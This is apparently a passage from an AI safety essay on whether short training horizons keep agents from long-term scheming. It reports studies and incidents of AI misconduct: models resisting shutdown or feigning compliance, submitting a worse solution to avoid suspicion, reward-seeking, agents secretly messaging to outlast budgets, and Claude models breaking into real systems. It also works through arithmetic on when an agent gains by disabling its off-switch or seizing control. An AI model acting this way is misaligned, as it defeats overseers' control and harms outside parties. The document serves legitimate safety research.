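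Developers who don't use population-based training still run a kind of outer loop if they train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best over months of use. This selection is much weaker, because choosing the best of 16 versions amounts to four yes-or-no choices, while a training run involves many updates. It is unclear whether such weak selection is enough to bring out far-sighted behaviour.

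### Goals that reach beyond the episode

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a model might develop beyond-episode goals, which are goals about what happens after the period in which training can reward or penalise it. A model needs such a goal to scheme, which means to behave well now in order to have power later.

His basic argument against expecting such goals is that training doesn't directly push a model to have them. If they ever lead the model to give up reward within the episode, training also works against them. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year. Even year-long episodes don't push a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because nothing that happens then can affect its training.

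The argument has an exception, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming. A model may perform well in training as a means to some other end, such as keeping developers from changing its goals. Its distant goal then does not reduce its reward, so training does not penalise the goal.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to quantify this by applying the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in how common a trait is to the covariance between the trait and reward, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

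Suppose that in a fifth of its attempts at a task, a model considers what will happen after the episode. The other attempts earn a reward of 0.5. Each round of training makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its average reward.

| Average reward when the model looks beyond the episode | Share of such attempts after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 61% |

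When looking ahead lowers reward, training makes it rarer, as the basic argument predicts. When it doesn't affect reward, it stays as common as it was, apart from chance. If the attempts that look further ahead also happen to be more careful, they can come to dominate even though looking ahead isn't itself rewarded. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the paper found this pattern in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of an action's quality. Under this same reward rule, traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

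Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals more likely. His most concrete reason is that, besides a distant goal, scheming may require habits of attention, beliefs about the future and practice in predicting long-term results. A model trained on month-long episodes would already have more of these, so training would have less to add. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future if it already cares about the next month than if it cares only about the next five minutes.

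Long episodes can also be dangerous even if the model has no goals beyond the episode. If an episode lasts a month, a model that wants only reward within that month would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward before the month ended.

### Short training for long-term results

Developers will often want results that take longer to arrive than any practical training episode. Carlsmith's example is a model meant to maximise a company's profit over the next year. Training it on many year-long attempts would take too long, so developers could instead reward its behaviour over a short period according to how much profit they think it will eventually bring. The reward would then arrive within the episode, but the developers would be hoping to produce a model that cares about profit after the episode ends.

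Developers who try to train a model to pursue long-term profit might not succeed, because the model could learn to please its evaluators instead. But if the evaluators judge well and are hard to manipulate, a model that pursues long-term profit may score as well as one that studies the evaluators, or better, because it spends no effort on studying them.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of training carries its own risk of scheming. Evaluators who forecast the effects of a decision can miss harm that they would see afterwards, like the overseer in Filan's example who expects a company's profit but not its cheating. Their ratings then cannot distinguish a model whose goal is honest success from one whose goal is success by any means. Developers relying on honesty to prevent scheming might therefore be unable to tell whether they had instilled it.

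Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used a similar argument against myopic training in general. Suppose a coding agent adds one feature to an app in each episode, and a human judge rates the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent can learn to earn high ratings by simulating the feature's release and counting the users it would attract. Each episode covers only one feature, but the agent now chooses its actions for their results over many months. This objection applies to MONA, which also rewards forecasts.

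Defenders of MONA can reply that training still strengthens only what the judge rates highly, whatever the agent's simulation shows. In situations that come up in training, this keeps the agent close to the judge's forecasts. But in a new situation with no judge, an agent that wants high ratings and one that wants more users could behave very differently.

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thought it would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible to produce a short-sighted agent by rewarding short-sighted behaviour without a better understanding of which solutions training tends to find. The commenter thought developers would probably need training methods that act on a model's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour.

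### Other ways a model could acquire a longer view

A language model learns from text written by people, most of whom make long-term plans. If someone asks the model how a famous executive would run a company, it may adopt the executive's long-term goals as well as their style. Later training on short tasks does not necessarily remove the model's ability to adopt such goals, and users often find ways to make models act against that training.

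Simplicity could also favour long-term goals. "Keep payments safe" is a shorter description than "keep payments safe until midnight", so if training tends to find simple goals, it might leave out the time limit. Carlsmith notes that simplicity doesn't clearly explain why longer episodes would be riskier, because "five minutes" is no simpler than "a month". A goal with no time limit might still be simpler than either. It is unclear how closely a goal's simplicity in words matches its simplicity inside a neural network.

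Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, describes how training could lengthen a model's horizon because a longer horizon increases reward today. Suppose the agent in the payment case cares only about flaws that affect refunds, and only within the current day. It loses points because it neglects other flaws. Training could fix this by making it care about all flaws. But if the agent understood its own training, caring about refunds over the coming years would also raise its score, because it would then report every flaw for now to give developers no reason to change its goal. Hubinger argues that if the intended goal is complicated, extending the time limit may be the smaller change.

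There are reasons to doubt that training would take this path. It requires a model that already knows how training works and can act on that knowledge. Training also improves a model in small steps, and a slightly longer horizon brings no extra reward unless it extends past the next training update, so the intermediate steps may go unrewarded. And a model that knows what its developers want could instead come to pursue exactly that, which may be an equally small change.

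### Reward-seeking in recent models

If short-horizon training worked as its supporters hope, it could plausibly produce a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode. There is now some evidence that reinforcement learning can make models care more about reward, or at least act as if they do.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model that aims for a high score from its grader (the program that scores its answers) usually behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs in which the grader and the developers favor different behavior. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such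 as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If each copy does more of what it was taught the grader rewards than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

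| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little.

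*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase seen in o3. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce it.

Variety in training may be part of the explanation. Trying to satisfy the grader earns reward in many environments, while a habit suited to one kind of task earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity lets it dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues add that models with more situational awareness can discover reward-seeking more easily, even without more training.

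Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could eventually use such measurements to determine whether looking beyond the episode becomes more common because it earns reward or because it occurs alongside another trait that does.

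None of this shows that o3 cared about anything after the episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later, but their measurement gives the same result for both. Other incidents are just as ambiguous. They describe an Anthropic model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have been trying to avoid a lower grade in the same episode or some consequence afterwards.

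Reward in the current episode is also only one of the goals a successful model might have. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training, but calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. An agent that wants training to preserve its present tendencies could earn as much reward as one that wants reward itself, but its goal would lie beyond the episode.

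### Models that think about their own training

The most direct evidence of a longer view comes from models' written reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered how its actions would affect future models and took this into account in deciding what to do. For example, it reasoned that developers might train on its output, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning. They noticed it while reviewing ordinary behavioural tests that did not mention training or future models.

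OpenAI found the same kind of reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. Sometimes the model avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes it considered the risk and went ahead. In other cases it added warnings with training in mind, or asked developers to exclude its output from training or give the attempt a negative reward. An agent that cared only about reward in the current episode would have no reason to ask for a negative reward.

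These cases are evidence against the claim that a model will consider only the period for which training rewards it. The models considered how a later model would behave, although no reward in the episode depended on it. The cases are weaker evidence about the models' goals. A model might reason this way because it has read a great deal about AI training, or because it expects a grader to approve of responsible-sounding concerns. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit in GLM-5.3 developed from elaborate reasoning about graders and reward. If so, a concern with near reward may have led the model to think about what happens later.

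In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers shared. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects similar cases and interprets them as signs of scheming without malice. In one, a GLM-5.3 transcript, the model reasons that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown. Safety researchers fear the opposite, but a model protecting a harmful goal would need the same ability to reason about its training. Højmark and Newman therefore want developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and disclose any they find.

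Questionnaires about patience are less informative. A researcher can ask a language model to choose between $100 today and $110 next month, vary the amounts and delays, and fit a discount curve to the answers. But the model receives no money, and its answers may reflect descriptions of human choices in its training data or a prediction of what a grader would prefer. A model could give very patient answers about money while optimizing only for its current grade. It could also advise people to take the $100 today while acting for years to protect its own goals.

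A better test would adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same beliefs about what earns reward now but opposite beliefs about how developers will use their behaviour to train later models. If the model cares only about the current episode, the two copies should behave alike.

### What a developer can infer

If developers know only that an agent's training horizon was one day, they can infer that training did not directly strengthen any action because of the reward it brought after that day. This inference holds only if no outer loop selected among learners and the learning algorithm did not credit the present action with the benefits of earlier ones. If the ratings included forecasts of later results, training may also have strengthened actions for those expected results.

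They can also expect the agent to be reluctant to give up reward within the day for a later gain, at least in situations like those it trained on. In the payment case, this gives some protection against a lie that would lose the agent a point, but none against preparations that lose it no reward. For example, if the agent could leave itself a hidden way back into the payment system without losing any reward, one-day training would neither encourage nor discourage this.

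The training horizon is even weaker evidence of how an agent will behave once training has ended. An agent with a distant goal will avoid losing a point only as long as it expects the point to affect what happens to it. Developers would therefore need evidence about the agent's goal, either from tests that change what it believes about the future or from its internal workings. A long training horizon doesn't prove that an agent has a distant goal either, since a model trained on month-long episodes may care about nothing beyond the month.

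## What a short-sighted agent can still do as planning improves

If developers manage to build an agent whose own goals discount the future or stop at a cutoff, better planning does not change that limit. But a better planner may give up less when it resists people, succeed more often, gain more from success and finish sooner. Each of these changes can make resistance worthwhile to the agent.

### Cheaper, surer and more profitable resistance

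In Saklakov's model of confrontation, an agent weighs complying with people, who may shut it down at any step, against removing their control at a one-time cost C. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, confrontation leaves the agent about 1.3 points worse off than compliance if C is 50 points, but about 47.8 points better off if C is 1 point. A planner could move from the first case to the second by finding a way to disable its off-switch that disrupts less of its work.

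At γ = 0.9 and the same risk, reducing the agent's other losses from a takeover isn't enough to make it worthwhile, because the ordinary reward the agent gives up during the takeover is still worth more to it than freedom from shutdown. But if it could keep a fifth of its normal reward during the takeover and had no other losses, the takeover would be worthwhile.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds and leaves the reward per step unchanged. The following extension, which is not in Saklakov's paper, drops both assumptions. Let q be the chance that a takeover succeeds and m the number by which success multiplies the agent's reward per step, and suppose that people shut the agent down at once if it fails. With a normal reward of 1 point per step, confronting is then worth

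−C + qmγ/(1−γ)

while complying is still worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)), where p is the chance of shutdown per step.

At γ = 0.9, p = 0.01 and C = 1, a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth 9m − 1 points, and complying is worth 9.17. The agent gains by confronting people if control would raise its reward per step by more than about 13%. Control might do that by giving the agent more computing power or removing checks that slow it down.

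The next table shows the lowest chance of success at which confrontation is worthwhile, again assuming a 1% risk of shutdown and a loss of 1 point.

| γ | Reward per step unchanged | Reward doubled | Reward ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 0.5 | never pays | never pays | 30% |
| 0.9 | never pays | 57% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 52% | 26% | 5% |

Even the agent with γ = 0.5, whose effective horizon is two steps, will risk a takeover attempt if the possible reward is large enough. Improvements also reinforce one another, because the formula multiplies the chance of success, q, by the reward multiplier, m. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 has a 40% chance of doubling its reward. Confronting is worth 6.2 points, so the agent complies. If better planning raises both numbers by half, to a 60% chance of tripling the reward, confronting is worth 15.2 points.

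Only a discount factor of γ = 0 or a hard cutoff makes an agent ignore later rewards however large they are, and a hard cutoff does so only for rewards that arrive after it. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the next 14 steps and none to later ones. If it complies, it earns 1 point per step with a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, for an expected total of 13.1 points. If it attempts a takeover, it is certain to succeed, but it earns nothing until the takeover is complete and 2 points per step afterward. A takeover that needs 14 steps is therefore worth nothing to the agent. One that needs 10 steps is worth 8 points, so the agent still complies. One that needs 7 steps is worth 14 points, so the agent attempts it. A fixed cutoff can therefore stop deterring a takeover once the agent learns to complete one in fewer steps.

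Neither discounting nor a short planning horizon prevents harmful actions that bring immediate reward. As agents improve, they can also do more in a single step. A coding agent, for example, may write and run an entire program as one action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise shorter steps for more capable agents.

### Steps and clock time

A discount factor applies once per step, but people usually think about an agent's horizon in hours or days, and a faster agent takes more steps in the same time. An agent that acts once a day can take 14 actions within a 14-day limit, while one that acts once a minute can take 20,160. A limit in clock time therefore allows more planning and action as the agent gets faster.

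A limit measured in steps has the opposite effect on slow plans. At γ = 0.9 per action, a result ten days away keeps 35% of its value for an agent that acts once a day and practically none for one that acts every minute. The faster agent would be useless for work that depends on slow events, such as an experiment that runs overnight. To keep a discount of 0.9 per day, engineers would have to set the faster agent's γ to about 0.99993 per action.

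That adjustment can undo the protection. Take an agent that earns 1 point a day, discounts by 0.9 a day and faces a 1% risk of shutdown each day. If it acts once a day, it complies, because a takeover would use up a full day's reward. If it acts ten times a day and can still take over in one action, the takeover uses up only a tenth of a day's reward. The agent then gains about 0.73 points by taking over, assuming it loses nothing else, even though its daily discount and daily risk are unchanged. If the engineers had kept γ at 0.9 per action, the faster agent would have complied. The risk per action is only about 0.1%, which raises the γ above which the agent would take over from 0.91 to 0.97, again assuming no other loss.

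Agents can also get around a limit by passing work to other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. They attacked the company mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their own tasks. Agents near the end of their budgets passed notes to others with more left, so the project could continue past the limit on any single run. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own reward in the current episode would have no direct reason to do this.

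### Refusing to stop before a task is finished

An agent can resist shutdown without aiming to survive for years. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), the paper on the experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish suggest that models resisted in order to finish the task at hand, though ambiguous instructions may explain part of the result.

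*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that are told to stop in the middle of a job and may not know whether the message comes from their operator or an attacker. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and issuing further commands for the task all counted as non-compliance.

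The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to repair), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' conversations with coding agents). They used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the signature check and sent the request as ordinary text. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench then rose for every model except one.

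| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

A high rate without the check isn't always a fault, because an agent that ignores unverified requests is harder for an attacker to stop. In a test with fake stop requests hidden in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed only one.

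Doubt about the sender does not explain every refusal, since 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the system had confirmed the signature. A second model sorted the reasons agents gave. They said the task came first in 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat, and cited being nearly finished in another 14%, 5% and 8%. Kimi K3 verified one request and still postponed stopping, saying that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". It took a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry. These stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave none.

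A low discount factor can make this motive grow sharply as the agent nears the end of a task. If finishing earns 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at 0.12 points 20 steps from the end and 0.81 points two steps from the end. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the value rises only from 0.82 to 0.98. A short-sighted agent should therefore accept a request to stop much more readily early in a task than near the end.

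The test results only partly fit this pattern. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last, and agents more often said they were nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked near the middle and fell towards the end, partly because early requests made Qwen more suspicious. On SWE-chat, it hardly varied. The tests also blocked the agents' commands and measured only their responses to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have passed.

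Other experiments find signs of concern over a longer horizon. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated person asked an agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting deletion or handing its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse such outcomes in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rate is higher than in ShutdownMod partly because it includes arguing and stalling. In 43% of the episodes with such attempts, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed.

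When the scenario threatened the agent with a restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked what the person wanted fell from 24% to 12%. Of the eight changes the researchers tried, this was the only one that reduced resistance in which agents cited their own fate. Four others reduced resistance in which agents cited the task. Impatience might weaken an agent's concern about permanent deletion, since most of what deletion takes away lies in the future. It would do much less to weaken concern about a task that the agent could finish in a few more steps. The scenarios can't establish that the models had either motive, because a model merely playing a character with a survival instinct could behave the same way.

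*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how agents behave when breaking a rule would help with an ordinary job. In one of seven tasks, an agent had to submit analyses before its machine shut down. It could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Across ten models, agents took forbidden or otherwise suspect shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

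The largest increase, 15.7 percentage points, came when the researchers blocked the official route and left the shortcut as the only way to finish. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The most important factor was whether the agent needed the shortcut to complete its current job, and all the jobs were short. A limit that still gave the agent a reason to finish the job would leave this incentive in place.

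### Attacks on real systems during assigned tasks

The most serious evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were working on capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic had explained in a first report in July that these tasks require a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the flag. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

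Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious software package that it expected its fictional target to install. It spent most of the run trying to get an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. It published the package at about action 1,400, and 15 outside machines installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account.

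Anthropic found no evidence of coordination between agents, attempts to evade oversight, or goals beyond the assigned task. Each model might have been able to capture the flag before its run ended, so removing any incentive that extended past the run would not have changed its incentive to capture the flag.

The effect of a tighter limit would have depended on whether it was measured in hours or actions. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a two-day cutoff would have excluded none of them. A discount per action could have removed the reason for such a long effort. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,330 actions away, roughly the distance between Mythos 5's decision and the first package, keeps less than two millionths of its value. But the model could not have known at the start how long the plan would take, and each next attempt may have looked close to success. The same discount would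 also have undermined legitimate work, such as the roughly 1,800 actions Opus 4.7 spent on the permitted target before it turned to the real company.

Anthropic's experiments point to causes that have little to do with patience, including biased reasoning. During the incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated and clearly labelled its evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it likely to come from real systems. Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on at about the same rate, though a blunt statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

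Another cause is momentum, where an agent continues because it has already started. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last text in the model's context, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent that continues for this reason isn't weighing a distant reward, so a lower discount factor might not make it stop.

Having no way to quit also contributed to these incidents. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target had gone offline. When researchers replayed the run with an option to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task before it attacked anyone, but the command did not work. Opus 4.7's behavior depended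 more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. It identified the company as real but assumed it had permission, and it stopped in every replay that included a firm notice that it did not.

The configuration error exposed these tendencies, but they also appeared without it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

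To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the problem in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Whenever the models did severe harm, they treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake, and both were in fact simulated. But the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that a newer model can be safer without a shorter horizon. Anthropic attributes part of the difference to training on tasks where the only rewarded behaviour is accepting failure.

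### What a low discount factor is still worth

As an agent gets better at planning, developers have less reason to keep γ low for performance and more reason to keep it low for safety, but the same γ also prevents less harm. On tasks whose results come much later, developers who keep γ low therefore lose more and more useful work while getting less protection.

A low discount factor can still give considerable protection. In the extended confrontation model, with a 1% risk of shutdown, a 1-point penalty for taking control and certain success, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains by taking control even if that cuts its reward per step almost in half. At γ = 0.7, control would have to raise the reward per step by 82% for the agent to gain. On some tasks, such as the bus-engine example, both values of γ give the same policy, so a developer would lose nothing by choosing the lower one.

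A low γ also makes other deterrents, such as a trained aversion to taking control, more effective. If taking control is certain to succeed and would double the agent's reward per step, a total cost of 9 points is enough to deter an agent with γ = 0.9, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept any cost up to about 148 points.

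## Whether long tasks can be done without far-sighted agents

Developers may keep an agent's planning horizon short for safety even after the agent no longer needs that limit, but they then give up whatever only a longer horizon would have achieved. Thornley expects any impatience to make an agent less useful, and Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat. The loss is smaller when people can do more of the looking ahead for the agent.

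### Recognising a good plan

Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan and then, as events unfold, one next step at a time. It cares only about the reward the person gives for the current proposal. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to propose steps that really do lead to the billion. The person gets a year-long plan they could never have devised, from an AI that has nothing to gain from having power months later.

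This works only if you can tell a good step from one that merely looks good, and if the AI can't seize control of the reward. When the first condition fails, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is a milder failure than plans designed for a takeover.

He thinks much AI safety research fits the same pattern. Models can write papers, find bugs, run short experiments and probe a system's security, and people can judge the results fairly quickly. But some long tasks may be too hard for people even to check. He also accepts that it is fair to worry that someone could easily turn a powerful short-sighted agent into a long-term planner.

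Short-sightedness also has a drawback for safety. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A short-sighted agent doesn't take such distant harm into account, so people have to foresee it themselves and mark down answers that could lead to it.

### A year's work in fifty pieces

A hospital group wants to move the records of 100 departments to a new system. A human expert, converting two departments a week, would need 50 weeks. The group instead gives the job to a short-sighted agent in pieces that would each take the expert a week, and a reviewer rates each piece separately.

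The agent could spend its first six pieces of work building a conversion tool that doubles its speed. The whole job would then take 6 + 25 = 31 pieces. If the reviewer rates each piece by the number of departments converted, work on the tool scores zero and the agent never builds it. If the reviewer rates each piece by how much work they expect to remain, the agent does build it, because 49 pieces would remain after an ordinary first piece, but only 30 after a first piece spent on the tool. The forecast needn't be accurate, because the agent will build the tool as long as the reviewer expects it to speed up conversion by more than about 14%, and the true speedup is 100%.

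Now suppose the agent thinks of two odd changes to the record format. Each takes one piece of work, and together they save seven, but either one alone saves nothing. A far-sighted agent would make both and finish in 26 pieces. The reviewer can't see what the first change is for and would rate it as a wasted piece, so the short-sighted agent skips both changes and takes 31. The group could save those five pieces if the agent explained both changes and the reviewer understood. The agent has a reason to explain them, since a convincing explanation raises today's rating.

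Work that divides into independent pieces loses nothing in this arrangement. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and converting departments one after another is much the same. When pieces depend on each other, someone has to manage the project as a whole. Two pieces can each pass review and still not fit together, and if the agent finds a fault in piece 12 while working on piece 25, it gains nothing by going back unless the reviewer rewards the repair.

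Reviewing also takes time. If the agent needs half a day for each piece and the reviewer another half, 31 pieces take 31 days. A far-sighted agent working without review would take 13. Both are far quicker than the expert's 250 working days, so the hospital group might accept the delay. But if agents become ten times as fast, the work takes about 17 days with review and 1.3 without. Human review therefore slows the work by a larger factor as agents speed up, unless reviewers accept larger pieces or hand some of the reviewing to other AI systems.

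### The advantage of planning far ahead

A short horizon would sacrifice little if planning far ahead brought little advantage. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that it brings less than people assume. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as they can with a program or a bridge design. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out.

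They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that people would lose control to it only if, in several key fields, the only powerful AIs were ones with long-term goals. Otherwise, people could use their own powerful AIs with short-term goals to write secure software and detect attacks.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A person runs the first, with AI engineers and AI advisers that can explain how a decision improves some measure, for example how selling at a loss gains market share. An AI runs the second, using a strategy that can be justified only by a vast tree of moves and countermoves and that works only if the firm follows it to the end. Such strategies win at chess, but markets are much less predictable. Elaborate weather models forecast much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but hardly better for distant dates. Compounding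 errors in a planner's model limit its planning in the same way.

They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The jobs with the longest horizons therefore don't seem to go to the people who are best at processing information. This is weak evidence, because running a company takes experience and abilities that the test doesn't measure, and firms may not choose the most able candidates. The company heads also earned three times as much as the doctors, which suggests that owners believe the heads' ability matters a great deal.

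Unpredictability limits forecasting more than it limits steering. An agent that revises its plan every week doesn't need an accurate forecast for the year, and money and access are useful however events turn out. But the firm with a human head can also change course every week. The real disagreement is over whether some valuable plans have early steps that people couldn't recognise as good, even with an explanation. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI needs only one such plan to work, so an argument against such plans has to cover every case. Another commenter objected that science has long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to proving the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture when it wasn't at all obvious that the route would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later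 completed the proof.

Part of the essay's case is that it is hard to train systems on distant rewards. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. At a 5% risk per step, 60% of attempts survive 10 steps and 0.6% survive 100. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and expected such systems not to sacrifice reward on one task for more on the next. They argued, for example, that a programming agent that writes the tests for its own future work would have no reason to write a faulty test, because training maximises the reward for each task separately.

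That last condition is important because Farquhar and colleagues' agents wrote themselves easy tests when training added up the reward over several steps. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, so the condition often doesn't hold.

### Far-sightedness as a by-product

A firm could also end up with a far-sighted agent without wanting one. Suppose it trains a coding agent by running the agent's programs and measuring the results for an hour. Some versions learn to fake the measurements, for instance by deleting users' complaints. Weeks later the firm discovers this, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. Honest versions survive the correction, and so do versions that fake results only in ways the firm will never notice. The second kind has to care about what people will find out weeks from now.

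Suppose a firm is choosing among 100 candidate agents. Of these, 80 fake results whenever it helps within the hour, 15 are honest, and 5 have distant goals and behave well because they expect a later check. If the firm removes the 80, the far-sighted share rises from 5% to 25%, even though the firm was only trying to get good code.

The firm could instead judge the code by reading it and never reward measured results. It would then lose useful feedback, and the loss would grow as the code became harder for people to evaluate.

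Defenders of short-horizon systems doubt that agents could hide their tampering so well. They expect some cases to come to light and alarm people long before any disaster. Others worry that retraining stops the visible tampering quickly and cheaply, so a busy firm has little reason to look for the cause. Which of these happens depends partly on whether firms test an agent's motives or only count the tampering they detect.

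### How long a task agents can finish

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence on long tasks. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then tries each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance. The chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. Among tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

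Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) were among the researchers who introduced the measure, and they reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster since then. The later figures below come from METR, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable.
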